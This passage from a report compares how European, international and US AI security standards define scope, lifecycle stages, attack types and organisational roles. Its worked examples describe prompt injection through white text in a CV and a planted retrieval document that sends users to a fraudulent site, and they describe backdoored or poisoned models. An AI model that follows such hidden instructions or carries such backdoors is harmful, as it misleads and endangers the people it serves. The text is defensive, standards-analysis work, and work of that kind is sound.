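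ETSI's standard does apply to the company, because its Developers include anyone responsible for creating or adapting a model, whether proprietary or open-source. ETSI warns that some of their provisions are "less applicable" to systems involving open-source models, but does not list them. Some are easy to identify:

- A limit on how often customers can query a model through an interface is no use against someone who runs a downloaded copy.
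- Protection for confidential weights has no purpose once the weights are public.
- The company can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it.

Other provisions suit open-weight models well. ETSI requires Developers to publish cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file) for any model components they make available. The recruitment firm can use these to check that nobody has altered its download. The firm must also re-run evaluations on a released model before using it. For checks on training data, however, ETSI refers readers to "relevant provisions for open source" in clause 5.2.2, but that clause contains none.

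### Where one system ends

ISO/IEC defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. When an agent is built from several models, it is difficult to decide how many systems there are. An agent that books business trips, for example, might use one model to read web pages, another to plan the journey and a third to check the plan against the company's expense rules, while ordinary software makes the payments.

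All three models fit CEN-CENELEC's description of parts of one AI system. But if the builder rents the page reader from another company as an online service, the reader may also be a complete AI system with its own provider. Neither definition rules out one AI system containing another.

The number of systems affects how a builder applies ETSI's requirement to limit and assess an AI system's permissions on other systems. If the three models count as one system, the requirement covers the agent's access to the payment software but not the page reader's access to the planner. A web page could contain hidden instructions that the page reader passes to the planner, and the requirement would not oblige anyone to assess that route. If the page reader counts as a separate system, the builder must also assess its access to the planner.

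The builder would be wise to take the second approach, whatever the definitions allow. ETSI's general requirement to analyse threats supports this, and the asset inventory it requires must include the assets' "interdependencies/connectivity", which should reveal the connection.

### What "training" means

ETSI defines training twice. It defines "model training" as determining or improving the parameters of a machine-learning model using training data, and "training" as teaching an AI model by "exposing it to labelled data" and adjusting its parameters to reduce errors.

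The second definition suits a classifier that learns from photographs labelled "dog" or "wolf", but it poorly describes how a language model learns. In the first and longest stage of training, the model usually learns to predict the next word or part of a word in vast amounts of ordinary text. Nobody has to label the text because it already contains the right answers. In later stages, developers may have the model write its own answers and adjust it according to their scores, which also does not require labelled examples of correct answers.

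One could defend ETSI by treating the next word as a label, since ISO/IEC defines a label as a "target variable assigned to a sample" and does not say that a person must assign it. This reading covers next-word prediction but fits training by scores only loosely. It fails for methods that sort data into groups without any target.

The duty to document the origin of training data should cover unlabelled web pages, even though a developer could argue from the literal definition of "training" that it does not. ETSI defines training data as data used to train a model, so pages that fall outside "training" would also fall outside the duty. But ETSI expressly includes generative AI in the standard's scope, and its recommendations on documentation mention the address of a "scraped page" and feedback from people. The drafters clearly had language models in mind, and they could delete the entry for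 "training" without losing anything, because "model training" already serves the purpose.

CEN-CENELEC avoids the problem in prEN 18282 by following the AI Act, which defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters". This definition covers both photographs and web pages. The draft also classes fine-tuning data, which are used to adapt an already trained model, as a subset of training data. The recruitment firm would therefore be supplying training data if it adjusted the downloaded model with old job applications, even though another company had done most of the training.

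### High-risk systems and all the others

The documents also differ in which AI systems they cover. ETSI does not limit what a system is used for, and ISO/IEC 27090 is open to any organisation that develops or uses AI. prEN 18282 covers systems according to their legal category, which for most products depends on their use. A product that uses an image model to sort holiday photographs would not be high-risk, but one that uses the same model to help police identify suspects could be.

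CEN-CENELEC is inconsistent about whether the standard is limited to high-risk AI systems. The scope clause names only those systems, but the introduction says the document "can also apply" to others. The project abstract, which CEN-CENELEC's German member DIN publishes, refers to AI systems in general and describes the standard as "primarily intended" for organisations that supply high-risk ones.

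The maker of the holiday-photo product can use prEN 18282 as a source of good practice. It is less clear whether the maker could claim conformity, because the scope clause does not cover the product and the introduction is not binding. Once the standard is final, a buyer who wants a low-risk product built to it should probably state in the contract that the requirements apply as if the product were high-risk.

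### Research that ends up in use

ETSI's exclusion for academic research depends on the researchers' intention never to deploy the system, but that intention can change. For example, a university group might train a model on lung scans for a journal article, and two years later a hospital might want to use it.

The exclusion no longer fits, but some of the work the standard requires should have been done during development. For example, developers have to keep an audit trail and document where public training data came from. A group that kept no such records may be unable to reconstruct them.

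The hospital can still use the model under ETSI's standard. A System Operator that chooses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, for example because there was no other supplier, and share the justification with the people who use the system. The justification can't recover the model's missing history, and neither can the required risk assessment, controls and testing. If someone reports that a public collection of scans was poisoned, the hospital may have no way to find out whether its model was trained on those scans.

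The AI Act also exempts research and development on a system before it goes on the market or into service, but the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Once the hospital's model becomes part of a high-risk system, prEN 18282 applies to that system "over the life cycle", including stages already completed. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", CEN-CENELEC lets the provider use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This allowance seems meant for immature techniques rather than lost records, so it may not excuse the gaps in the hospital supplier's records.

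A research group that thinks its model might later be useful would do better to keep the records from the start. Writing down the source and date of each dataset takes little time during the project but may be impossible afterwards.

### Two ways to divide a system's life

ISO/IEC divides the life of an AI system into eight stages, and ETSI divides it into five phases. ETSI maps its design and development phases to the same stage, so its five phases match only four of the eight stages. Based on the last column of the table, some of ETSI's provisions still appear to fit the other four stages.

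| ISO/IEC 22989 stage | Matching ETSI phase | Examples from EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | None | Required: an assessment of needs and security risks when deciding whether to create a system |
| Design and development | Design; development | Required: an audit trail and separate development environments |
| Verification and validation | None | Required: security testing before release and testing before deployment |
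| Deployment | Deployment | Required: guidance for users and information about how the system will use their data |
| Operation and monitoring | Maintenance | Required: logs of system and user actions |
| Continuous validation | None | Recommended: analysis of logs to check that outputs are still as desired |
| Re-evaluation | None | Recommended: new security tests after a major update |
| Retirement | End of life | Required: secure deletion of data and configuration details |

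A company that files its evidence by ISO/IEC stage and relies only on ETSI's mapping would have nothing to file under four of the eight stages. The most surprising gap is verification and validation, since ETSI devotes one of its 13 principles to testing. ETSI places that principle under development, although System Operators have to carry out some of the tests just before deployment.

The gaps after deployment matter more in practice. A model can change through continuous learning, which ISO/IEC defines as incremental training during operation. When that leads to a revised model, ETSI requires new checks on the data. But it only recommends new security testing, even after a major update, so a company could test its model thoroughly once, retrain it every month and still conform.

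Retirement is simplest when one organisation holds every copy of a model. The developer of an open-weight model can delete its own files but not the copies that other people have downloaded. ETSI also requires secure disposal when a Developer transfers or shares ownership of a model. That makes sense for a copy the seller still has after a sale, but two organisations that share a model presumably both want to keep it.

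## What the attacks are called

Once an organisation knows that a standard covers its system, it still has to match the attacks it worries about to the names in the text. ETSI defines only three attacks in EN 304 223: adversarial attack, data poisoning and model inversion. CEN-CENELEC has entries for at least nine in prEN 18282. The current edition of AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives NIST's names for attacks, and ISO/IEC 27090 has its own list of threats.

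ETSI's technical specification TS 104 050, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), sorts attacks by whether they make a model learn, do or reveal the wrong thing.

### Making a model learn the wrong thing

Suppose an online shop trains a model on customer reviews to decide which kettles to recommend. A manufacturer posts several hundred fake reviews, and the next version of the model favours its kettles. This kind of attack is called data poisoning, and the amount of bad data can be tiny. *Data poisoning*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, cites a simulated attack that replaced 0.001% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in a public collection of training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors.

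ETSI describes data poisoning as introducing malicious data into training datasets. In CEN-CENELEC's definition the attacker "manipulates" the data, and in NIST's the attacker controls part of it. The difference matters when an attacker deletes data, for example if a manufacturer has a friend at a shop delete bad reviews that would be used for training. Deletion manipulates the data but introduces nothing, so ETSI's definition, read literally, does not cover it.

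Model poisoning means tampering with the model itself. For example, someone downloads an open-weight model, alters its weights so that it writes insecure code whenever a request mentions passwords, and uploads the result under a similar name. NIST defines the attack by the attacker's control of the model's parameters. Much of the research that Vassilev and colleagues discuss concerns federated learning, in which participants such as hospitals each train a copy of a model on their own patients' data and send only the changes to a central server, so one dishonest participant can send harmful changes.

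CEN-CENELEC's draft counts tampering with parameters, architectures, training processes or pre-trained components as model poisoning. Its scope clause, which follows the wording of the AI Act, mentions only pre-trained components. ETSI does not define model poisoning, although one provision warns of attackers who "rapidly poison a model" through its interface.

The same attack can have different names for different organisations. If an attacker poisons the training text of an open-weight model, the company that trained it has suffered data poisoning. For a recruitment firm that later builds the model into its software, the attack is model poisoning, because the firm has received a tampered pre-trained component. The firm should call it model poisoning, since the component is what it can test or replace.

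### Making a model do the wrong thing

In an evasion attack, the attacker controls the input but not the model. ETSI's example in TS 104 050 is a malware author who alters a program until a security product based on machine learning classifies it as harmless.

CEN-CENELEC defines two terms that its scope clause treats as interchangeable. An adversarial example is an input with "a small perturbation" that leads to very different and unwanted behaviour. Model evasion is an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs or classes of inputs. If the malware author gets past the scanner by padding the program with thousands of lines of harmless text, the attack is model evasion but doesn't use an adversarial example, because the change is not small. Vassilev and colleagues avoid this mismatch by treating small changes as common but not necessary.

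The definition of model evasion is also too wide, because it does not require the attacker to act through the model's input. For example, an attacker could poison a door lock's training photographs so that the lock accepts any face with yellow glasses. This alters correct behaviour on a class of inputs, so it fits the definition of model evasion as well as data poisoning. NIST calls this backdoor poisoning and classifies it separately from evasion.

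ETSI uses neither term in EN 304 223, which defines an "adversarial attack" as an attempt to manipulate a model with "specially crafted inputs" so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. This definition covers the malware, however much padding it has, and prompt injection, in which the crafted input contains instructions. A language model can confuse its instructions with the material it is working on because it receives both as a single text.

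In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives instructions straight to the system. A customer might tell a shop's chatbot to ignore its rules and approve a refund. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in something the system will read later. A job applicant might add a line of white text to a CV, telling the recruiter's AI assistant to rank it first. ETSI mentions the indirect kind in its introduction but defines neither.

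CEN-CENELEC defines both direct and indirect injection, but its definitions and notes conflict slightly when applied to the CV. The recruiter uploads the file herself, so the instructions arrive with the user's input at the time of interaction, which fits a note on direct injection. However, the definition of direct injection covers input that the attacker gives "directly" to the system, and the applicant never interacted with the system. The attack is therefore better classified as indirect. It is easier to classify under NIST's wording, where an attack is direct if the attacker is the system's main user and indirect if the attacker controls a resource that the model reads.

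Vassilev and colleagues also distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which means getting a model past restrictions on its output. Prompt injection exploits the mixing of untrusted text with instructions from someone more trusted, usually the application's developer. A person who coaxes a model with no developer instructions into explaining how to pick a lock has therefore jailbroken it without prompt injection. Under CEN-CENELEC's definition, however, this would be direct prompt injection if the answer is contrary to the system's intended use.

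### Making a model reveal something

In a model inversion attack, an attacker uses a model's outputs to infer what its training data looked like. For example, if a company trains a face-recognition model on photos of its staff, an attacker who knows only an employee's name can repeatedly alter a picture, keep the changes that raise the model's confidence that it shows her, and end up with an image that resembles her face.

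The definitions disagree about how much the attacker has to recover:

- In EN 304 223, ETSI includes any sensitive information about the training data that an attacker infers from the model's outputs.
- In TS 104 050, ETSI uses the term for reconstructing examples from the training data.
- Vassilev and colleagues use it for reconstructing a typical member of a class, such as a face that resembles the employee's photographs but matches none of them. They call the recovery of actual records "data reconstruction".

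Membership inference means discovering that a particular record was in the training data. If a model trained at an HIV clinic is unusually confident about one man's record, an attacker may conclude that he was a patient there. This is sensitive information about training data, so it would count as model inversion under EN 304 223. Yet ETSI lists the two separately in its provision on threat modelling, without defining membership inference. CEN-CENELEC defines neither and names both only in a note on confidentiality attacks. In that note, the word "inference" in "membership inference" is cross-referenced to the entry for inference as reasoning from premises, which doesn't explain the attack.

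ETSI requires systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks", but it weakens this protection by calling model inversion a "privacy attack". Model inversion may also fall outside the requirement because an attacker may need only ordinary questions rather than crafted inputs. ETSI recommends including model inversion and membership inference in threat modelling, and checking that outputs do not let users reverse engineer the training data. The clearest requirement is that Developers who offer an interface to outside customers must apply controls that mitigate attacks through it.

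Model extraction means copying a model, typically by sending it many queries and studying the answers. CEN-CENELEC prefers "model theft" and lists four synonyms, including "model extraction attack". Its definition also includes copying "through direct access", so it covers the employee who copied model weights to a memory stick, though the draft's definition of cybersecurity does not. NIST's definition covers only extraction through queries, so it excludes the employee's copying. ETSI has no name for the attack and refers to reverse engineering instead.

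### The terms side by side

The ISO/IEC column combines the list of threats in the published standard, *ISO/IEC 27090*, with two definitions that CEN-CENELEC took from the 2025 draft.

| Attack | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 | ISO/IEC 27090 | NIST AI 100-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Malicious data in training datasets | Manipulated training data, plus data used in inference or retrieval | Manipulated training data, in the draft | Attacker controls part of the training data |
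| Model poisoning | Mentioned, not defined | Tampering with parameters, architecture, training or components | Listed beside data poisoning | Attacker controls the model's parameters |
| Evasion | Part of "adversarial attack" | "Model evasion"; "adversarial example" if the change is small | "Evasion" | "Evasion", often with small changes |
| Model inversion | Any sensitive information about training data | Named in a note | Listed with membership inference | Reconstruction of a typical member of a class |
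| Membership inference | Named, not defined | Named in a note | Listed with model inversion | Whether a record was in the training data |
| Model extraction | "Reverse engineer" | "Model theft", including direct access | "Model theft" in the draft, including direct access | Copying through queries |
| Direct prompt injection | Part of "adversarial attack" | Instructions given directly to the system | "Prompt injection" | A kind of "direct prompting attack" |
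| Indirect prompt injection | Named, not defined | Instructions hidden in data the system reads later | "Prompt injection" | Injection through a resource the model reads |

According to IsecT's website, ISO27001security, a companion ISO/IEC standard on AI and privacy, still a draft in early 2026, also covers membership inference, model inversion and poisoning. Readers may eventually have to compare two ISO/IEC accounts of the same attacks.

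### How NIST sorts attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system targeted, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. They divide attacks first by type of system. Predictive AI, such as a spam filter, is open to evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. For generative AI, such as a chatbot, the main groups are supply chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection.

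The kettle manufacturer's fake reviews would be classified under predictive AI and the training stage. The manufacturer wants a particular wrong answer, so its goal is an integrity violation. It can add training data but has little knowledge of the model, which it cannot see. If a rival flooded the shop with nonsense until the recommendations were useless, only the goal would differ, because the rival wants to damage availability. Both attacks are data poisoning, but the shop would notice the second much sooner.

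In NIST's terms, an attacker's remaining goal against predictive AI is to compromise privacy, which includes extracting a model. "Privacy" therefore covers a company's trade secrets as well as people's personal data. CEN-CENELEC puts model theft under "confidentiality attack", which is the clearer label.

Attackers of generative AI may also have misuse as a goal. Cisco describes misuse as using a model's abilities for malicious purposes, such as getting it to produce harmful content that supports a cyberattack. The model's owner may lose nothing. NIST's 2023 edition, which ETSI cites, called this group of attacks "abuse", so readers who follow ETSI's reference will find an outdated term.

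### From a list to an ontology

A taxonomy arranges things by a single relationship, "is a". In the threat tree that ETSI reproduces in TS 104 050, forgery is a manipulation and manipulation is a threat. ETSI adds AI attacks to the same tree, classifying data poisoning as a form of information corruption and incomplete data as a form of information loss.

Such a tree represents combined attacks poorly. The thief who used a stolen password to relabel the photographs of wolves committed both masquerade (posing as an authorised user) and information corruption. The tree lists the two separately and does not show that the thief needed the masquerade to corrupt the labels.

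An ontology can record that because it allows many kinds of relationship. It describes a field through classes, the attributes of their members, and links in the form subject, predicate, object. One link might be "the thief modifies the labels", and another could be "the labels are evidence for the model". ETSI similarly breaks a threat down into an asset, an agent and the agent's harmful action on the asset. A vulnerability is a weakness together with the threats that can exploit it. An engineer could then search a database for every asset that someone with a stolen password can modify, which isn't possible with only a list of attack names.

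ETSI also illustrates the idea with a linear equation, roughly Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ + µ. Y is the field to explain, each X is a concept, each β is the relationship of a concept to the field, and µ stands for concepts nobody has identified. The equation is only an analogy, because a relationship such as "modifies" is not a number and can't be multiplied by a concept such as "thief".

Despite its title, TS 104 050 adds little to the vocabulary of attacks. It defines seven terms, from artificial general intelligence to reasoning, and none is an attack. For other terms it relies on ISO/IEC 22989 and on ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement*. The same committee published EN 304 223 nine months later without citing TS 104 050. ETSI now classifies data poisoning as a type of information corruption in one document and as a type of adversarial attack in the other.

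### A borrowed definition

EN 304 223 puts data poisoning under the less suitable parent term. ETSI limits data poisoning to training datasets and classifies it as a type of adversarial attack, which it defines by crafted inputs. But ETSI defines input data as data for which a system calculates an output, and a fake review in a training set is there to change the model. The classification is fairly common, and NIST's title uses "adversarial machine learning" for the whole field. The simplest fix would be to widen the definition of adversarial attack. Until then, a company should assume that its duty to withstand adversarial attacks includes poisoning, because ETSI explicitly classifies it as one.

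CEN-CENELEC has a different problem, with a borrowed definition. The source note in prEN 18282 attributes "data poisoning attack" to the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27090 and records two changes. One replaces the phrase "data that the model uses to train to affect the AI system’s behaviour" with smoother wording, and the other adds a note. The definition ends with "including poisoning of data used during inference or retrieval processes", but the source note gives no origin for those words. If the list of changes is complete, they were already in the ISO/IEC draft. Otherwise, CEN-CENELEC widened the definition without recording it.

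The wider definition is hard to limit. CEN-CENELEC's entry for inference data covers user inputs, system prompts, sensor data and contextual information. If tampering with any of these is data poisoning, then the job applicant's hidden line and a sticker on a stop sign also count, and the separate entries for evasion and prompt injection become largely redundant. The wording is also awkward, because data used only during inference cannot be "included" in data used to train. The scope clause still describes data poisoning as manipulating "the training dataset". The drafters probably had stored material in mind, such as the documents an assistant searches, and should name it.

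The added note makes matters worse by giving "data manipulation" as another name for the attack. The term comes from ISO/IEC 19761, a standard for measuring the size of software, where it means any processing of data other than moving it, such as adding up invoices.

The source has changed since CEN-CENELEC borrowed from it. ISO/IEC published the final text in October 2026, five months after prEN 18282 went out for enquiry, so the drafters need to check both borrowed definitions against the published version.

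### What "control" means

The AI Act calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. CEN-CENELEC made each verb a separate term. In prEN 18282, a control is a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of threats or attacks over time. For example, if someone poisons a bank's fraud model, a rule that sends every payment above 10,000 euros to a human would be a control because it limits the loss, even though it doesn't keep the bad data out.

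In the ISO/IEC 27000 family, a control is any measure that modifies risk, such as door locks, staff training or backups. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 lists 93 controls in an annex. *prEN 40000-1-1*, another European draft vocabulary, similarly defines a product control as a measure on a product that modifies risk. These documents use "control" for what prEN 18282 calls a measure.

CEN-CENELEC took its definitions of attack, confidentiality, integrity and availability from the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, but not its definition of control. ISO/IEC has since drafted a new edition, so those references will need checking.

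The draft does not always use "control" in the narrow sense. Annex B, "Recommended organizational controls", covers good software engineering and security management, most of which is prevention. The heading under model poisoning is "Control - Impact limitation", while the other four groups of threats have only "Control". ETSI uses "control" widely without defining it, for instance for limits on how often customers can query a model.

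An auditor who works with ISO/IEC 27001 might ask a provider for its "controls" against data poisoning. If the provider interprets the word as prEN 18282 does, it could hand over the rule about large payments and leave out its data checks, which it has filed under "prevent". The auditor would then conclude that the provider does nothing to keep bad data out. Asking for "measures" would avoid this misunderstanding.

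NIST's taxonomy uses the word for something else again. There, "training data control" and "resource control" are abilities of the attacker.

### A document planted in the store

A law firm has an assistant that answers staff questions using retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a store of internal documents and adds the most relevant passages to each question, and the model answers from them. A temporary worker adds a document on travel expenses to the store, with an instruction in white text for the assistant to send anyone who claims expenses to a certain web page. Six weeks later, a lawyer asks about hotel prices. The assistant finds the document, follows the hidden instruction and directs her to a fraudulent site.

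Under EN 304 223 this is not data poisoning, because the store is not a training dataset and none of the model's parameters has changed. It is an adversarial attack by crafted input. It also matches the usual meaning of indirect prompt injection, for which ETSI has no definition. Several requirements follow:

- ETSI requires Developers and System Operators to design the assistant to withstand adversarial attacks.
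- They shall limit its permissions on other systems to what it needs. The assistant needs to read the store, so this would not have stopped the attack.
- System Operators shall log system and user actions, which should help the firm find out who saved the document. Analysing the logs for anomalies is only a recommendation.

ETSI also requires checks and sanitisation of data and inputs "when designing the model" and again when someone revises the model after user feedback or through continuous learning. The worker added the document to a finished system and nobody revised the model, so a firm that read the provision literally could never check new documents and still comply.

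Calling the attack poisoning would change little under ETSI's standard, which classes poisoning as a type of adversarial attack. The duty to document the source of training data would still not apply, because it covers only public training data.

Under prEN 18282, the attack is both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. It counts as data poisoning because the store holds data for "retrieval processes", and as indirect prompt injection because that definition mentions instructions in documents and retrieved information. The CEN-CENELEC draft gives data poisoning about two pages of measures, under all five headings, and a separate clause on testing resistance to it. Prompt injection seems to belong with threats related to generative AI, which get a page at most and no such headings. A provider that treats the attack only as prompt injection might therefore overlook the measures for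 poisoning, so it should work through both parts of the draft.

ISO/IEC 27090 lists poisoning and prompt injection separately. The hidden instructions make this attack prompt injection, and whether it is also poisoning depends on whether the final definition covers retrieval. The standard contains only guidance, so it requires no measures under either label. NIST's taxonomy also requires none. Vassilev and colleagues discuss knowledge base poisoning there as one form of indirect prompt injection.

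If the document in this case contained only a false limit for hotel prices and no instructions, it would not be prompt injection under prEN 18282, but it would still be poisoning. If the firm later trained the model on everything in the store, the original document would also become poisoned training data under ETSI's definition. Both terms can reasonably be used for one attack, because "poisoning" describes what the attacker tampered with and "prompt injection" describes how the tampering works.

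There is a good argument for treating the store like training data. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of the AI Exchange, points out that retrieved documents, like training data, influence what the model produces. The same checks on who can add material therefore make sense. Recovery is different, though. ETSI notes in TS 104 050 that it is extremely difficult to undo the effect of malicious data without significant retraining, whereas the law firm can delete one document. A definition that covers both cases should at least come with separate advice on recovering from each.

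### Attempts to align the vocabularies

The AI Exchange is the most ambitious attempt at a common vocabulary. OWASP wants it to align the AI Act, ISO/IEC 27090 and OWASP's own lists of the main threats, and describes its aim as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". It sorts threats mainly by where the attacker gets in. Slides by van der Veer (2024) divide them into threats through ordinary use, threats during development and threats to the running system. Model theft therefore appears both as a threat through use, where the attacker sends queries, and as a threat to the running system, where the attacker copies the model itself. CEN-CENELEC's term "model theft" does not distinguish between the two.

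MITRE's ATLAS sorts attacks by the attacker's tactics and techniques. It has separate entries for poisoning training data, poisoning a data store used in retrieval, and direct and indirect prompt injection. An analyst can give the law firm's incident two labels without having to choose between them, which works better for incident reports than a single name. ETSI cites ATLAS but does not match individual ATLAS techniques to its own three definitions.

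Other mappings work by searching for a word. HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies security programmes, keeps an entry on *data poisoning* that lists where other publications discuss it, including the ENISA survey, Australian government guidance and an ISO/IEC technical report. This helps readers find passages, but a shared heading does not show that two publications mean the same thing. The same method would match the data poisoning entries in EN 304 223 and prEN 18282, but the match would not account for the planted document.

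A better mapping would state how each pair of terms is related, which ETSI's ontology makes possible. For example, it could record that CEN-CENELEC's "data poisoning" is broader than ETSI's, and that CEN-CENELEC's "model theft" overlaps with NIST's "model extraction". Someone would have to maintain these links as editions change, and OWASP and MITRE cannot oblige a standards committee to adopt them. For now, a company that has to report under several documents should record what the attacker changed, when the change took effect and what resulted, then add each document's name for the attack.

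## Who is responsible: the roles each document defines

Suppose a bank downloads an open-weight language model, fine-tunes it on loan records bought from a data supplier, and runs it on a cloud service to assess people's loan applications. If someone has poisoned the records, the bank, the supplier, the cloud company and the company that released the model could each argue that detecting this was somebody else's job. ETSI, the AI Act, ISO/IEC and NIST all sort such organisations into roles, but they use different criteria.

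### ETSI: what an organisation does to the technology

ETSI defines five groups in EN 304 223:

- **Developers** are organisations or individuals "responsible for creating or adapting an AI model and/or system".
- **System Operators** are organisations responsible for "embedding/deploying an AI model and system within their infrastructure", for maintaining it afterwards, or for both. The group includes contractors who do this for others.
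- **Data Custodians** control "data permissions and the integrity of data" that a model or system needs, or set the policies for using and managing the data.
- **End-users** are employees and consumers who use an AI model and system "for any purpose".
- **Affected Entities** are individuals and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on their output.

One organisation can belong to several groups. ETSI gives the example of a business that creates a model and deploys it internally, which makes it both a Developer and a System Operator. An individual can be a Developer or a Data Custodian, but the definition of System Operators mentions only businesses and organisations. A volunteer who fine-tunes a chatbot and runs it on a server at home is therefore a Developer, but it is unclear whether she is also a System Operator, even though she does both jobs.

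The standard includes end-users mainly so that other roles will inform and protect them. End-users have one binding duty, to protect sensitive data such as training or test data. This duty makes sense for an employee with access to the data, but a consumer is unlikely to claim conformity with a European Standard.

"Data Custodian" replaced "data controller", the term in the British government's draft code. According to the UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), many respondents objected because "data controller" already has a meaning in data protection law, where it refers to whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A Data Custodian may look after data that isn't personal, such as data about wind turbines.

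### The AI Act: legal position when a product reaches the market

The roles in prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), come from the AI Act almost word for word:

- A **provider** "develops an AI system" or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service "under its own name or trademark". It makes no difference whether anyone pays.
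- A **deployer** uses an AI system "under its authority", except in "a personal non-professional activity".
- A **distributor** is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who "makes an AI system available on the Union market".
- An **operator** is any provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor.

CEN-CENELEC defines only three of the six kinds of operator. It leaves the Act to define an importer, who brings a system from a non-EU company onto the EU market, and an authorised representative, who acts in the EU for a provider based elsewhere.

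A company can be a provider without doing the technical work. If a supermarket chain pays a software house to build a shopping assistant and offers it under the chain's name, the provider is the chain, not the software house. ETSI would call the software house the Developer because it created the assistant.

The Act has no operator role for the employee who works with a system or the person whom its output affects. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), a study of the Act and explainable AI research, observes that the Act relies on the provider and the deployer to protect both. ETSI does give users a separate group.

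### ISO/IEC and NIST: more roles, fewer duties

The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), has the longest list of roles. It sorts mostly by who supplies, makes, buys or helps with AI. The contents page of the Australian edition, from Standards Australia (2023), gives the sub-roles as well:

| Role | Sub-roles |
|---|---|
| AI provider | AI platform provider; AI service or product provider |
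| AI producer | AI developer |
| AI customer | AI users |
| AI partner | AI system integrator; data provider; AI auditor; AI evaluator |
| AI subject | Data subject; other subjects |
| Relevant authorities | Policy makers; regulators |

ETSI's groups do not include auditors or regulators. The definitions are loose. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) reproduces the entry for an AI developer as an organisation or entity "concerned with the development of AI services and products", which could cover people who do no development work, such as the developer's accountant. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for AI applications* (2023), the final draft of a companion standard, uses a simpler grouping. It separates those who make an AI application from those who use it and those it affects, and it counts data providers among the makers.

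NIST's AI Risk Management Framework defines roles by task. It places "AI actors" along the stages of a system's life, from planning to use, so one company can contain many of them. NIST also considers it best practice to separate the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it. None of the other role systems includes this separation.

NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks* adds groups outside the organisation. Third-party entities carry out design and development tasks "in whole or in part" for an organisation that acquires their technology or services. NIST warns that their risk tolerance may differ from that organisation's. End users "use the system for specific purposes". Affected individuals and communities include everyone "directly or indirectly affected".

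ISO/IEC 22989 only names roles and NIST's framework is voluntary, so neither obliges anyone to act. ETSI addresses its requirements to the groups it defines, so those groups matter more in practice. The AI Act's roles matter most because they carry legal duties.

### Translating between ETSI and the AI Act

Alongside its definitions, ETSI partly maps its roles to those in the AI Act. Developers can be providers under the Act when they place a system on the market or put it into service. System Operators can be deployers, and "can also be AI providers if they make changes to the system". Because ETSI says only that these roles "can" apply, each organisation must work out its own position, and the two sets of roles do not correspond in several places.

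"Operator" is the most confusing term because the AI Act and ETSI define it differently. A company that develops a diagnostic system and sells it to hospitals is an operator under the AI Act, because every provider is one. It is not a System Operator in ETSI's sense unless it also deploys or maintains the system. Conversely, a contractor that only maintains a hospital's system is a System Operator but may not be any of the Act's six kinds of operator. In a contract, "the operator shall test the system" could therefore mean the hospital, the developer or an importer, so naming the company would be safer.

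"Provider" is used almost as inconsistently. Pivot Point Security (2025), a consultancy, quotes a definition from ISO/IEC 42001 under which an AI provider "provides products or services that uses one or more AI systems", and gives cloud hosts and data centres as examples. Bastion's *AI Roles in ISO 42001*, another company's guide to the standard, describes AI providers as organisations that develop AI systems for others to use. An airline that answers customers' questions with a bought chatbot is a provider under the definition Pivot Point quotes but not under Bastion's. The Australian Signals Directorate (2023) published guidelines for "providers" who build on models that another organisation hosts. None of these uses depends on whose name is on the product, which is central to the AI Act.

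ETSI's remark about changes refers to a real rule, in Article 25 of the Act. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
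- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still cooperate with the new provider, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) warns programmers about this rule because someone who thinks they are only adjusting an existing product may end up with a provider's obligations.

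ETSI's "if they make changes" covers some cases that Article 25 excludes and misses others that it includes. Under Article 25, a hospital that only changes the colour of the warnings in a diagnostic system does not become its provider, but a hospital that puts its own logo on an unchanged system normally does. ETSI's wording also fits poorly with its own groups, because anyone who adapts a system is a Developer as well as a System Operator.

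A company that runs an unmodified model is harder to classify. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) considers a company that runs a large language model on its own servers for its employees, without substantially modifying it or distributing it outside the company. It concludes that the company is generally a provider as well. ETSI's translation would suggest that the company is a deployer, since it has not changed the model. The paper's stricter reading is plausible if setting up a model with an interface counts as developing an AI system, which the company then puts into service for its own use. For an office assistant, the classification makes little difference because the duties are light when the use is not high-risk.

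Some roles have no counterpart. The Act has no Data Custodian, because it makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for the quality of the data, wherever they came from. It covers outside data suppliers only indirectly. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), from an Irish research centre, lists the relationship between a high-risk provider and its suppliers of "tools, services, components, or processes" among those the Act addresses. Article 25 requires the two sides to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. Whether a dataset is a "component" is open to argument.

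ETSI's standard has no distributor role. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), on which ETSI based its standard, includes a table of common cases that lists organisations selling models or components without developing or deploying them as probably outside the code. A company that only resells AI systems therefore has a legal role in the EU but may have nothing to do under either security document.

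### "Not directly affected"

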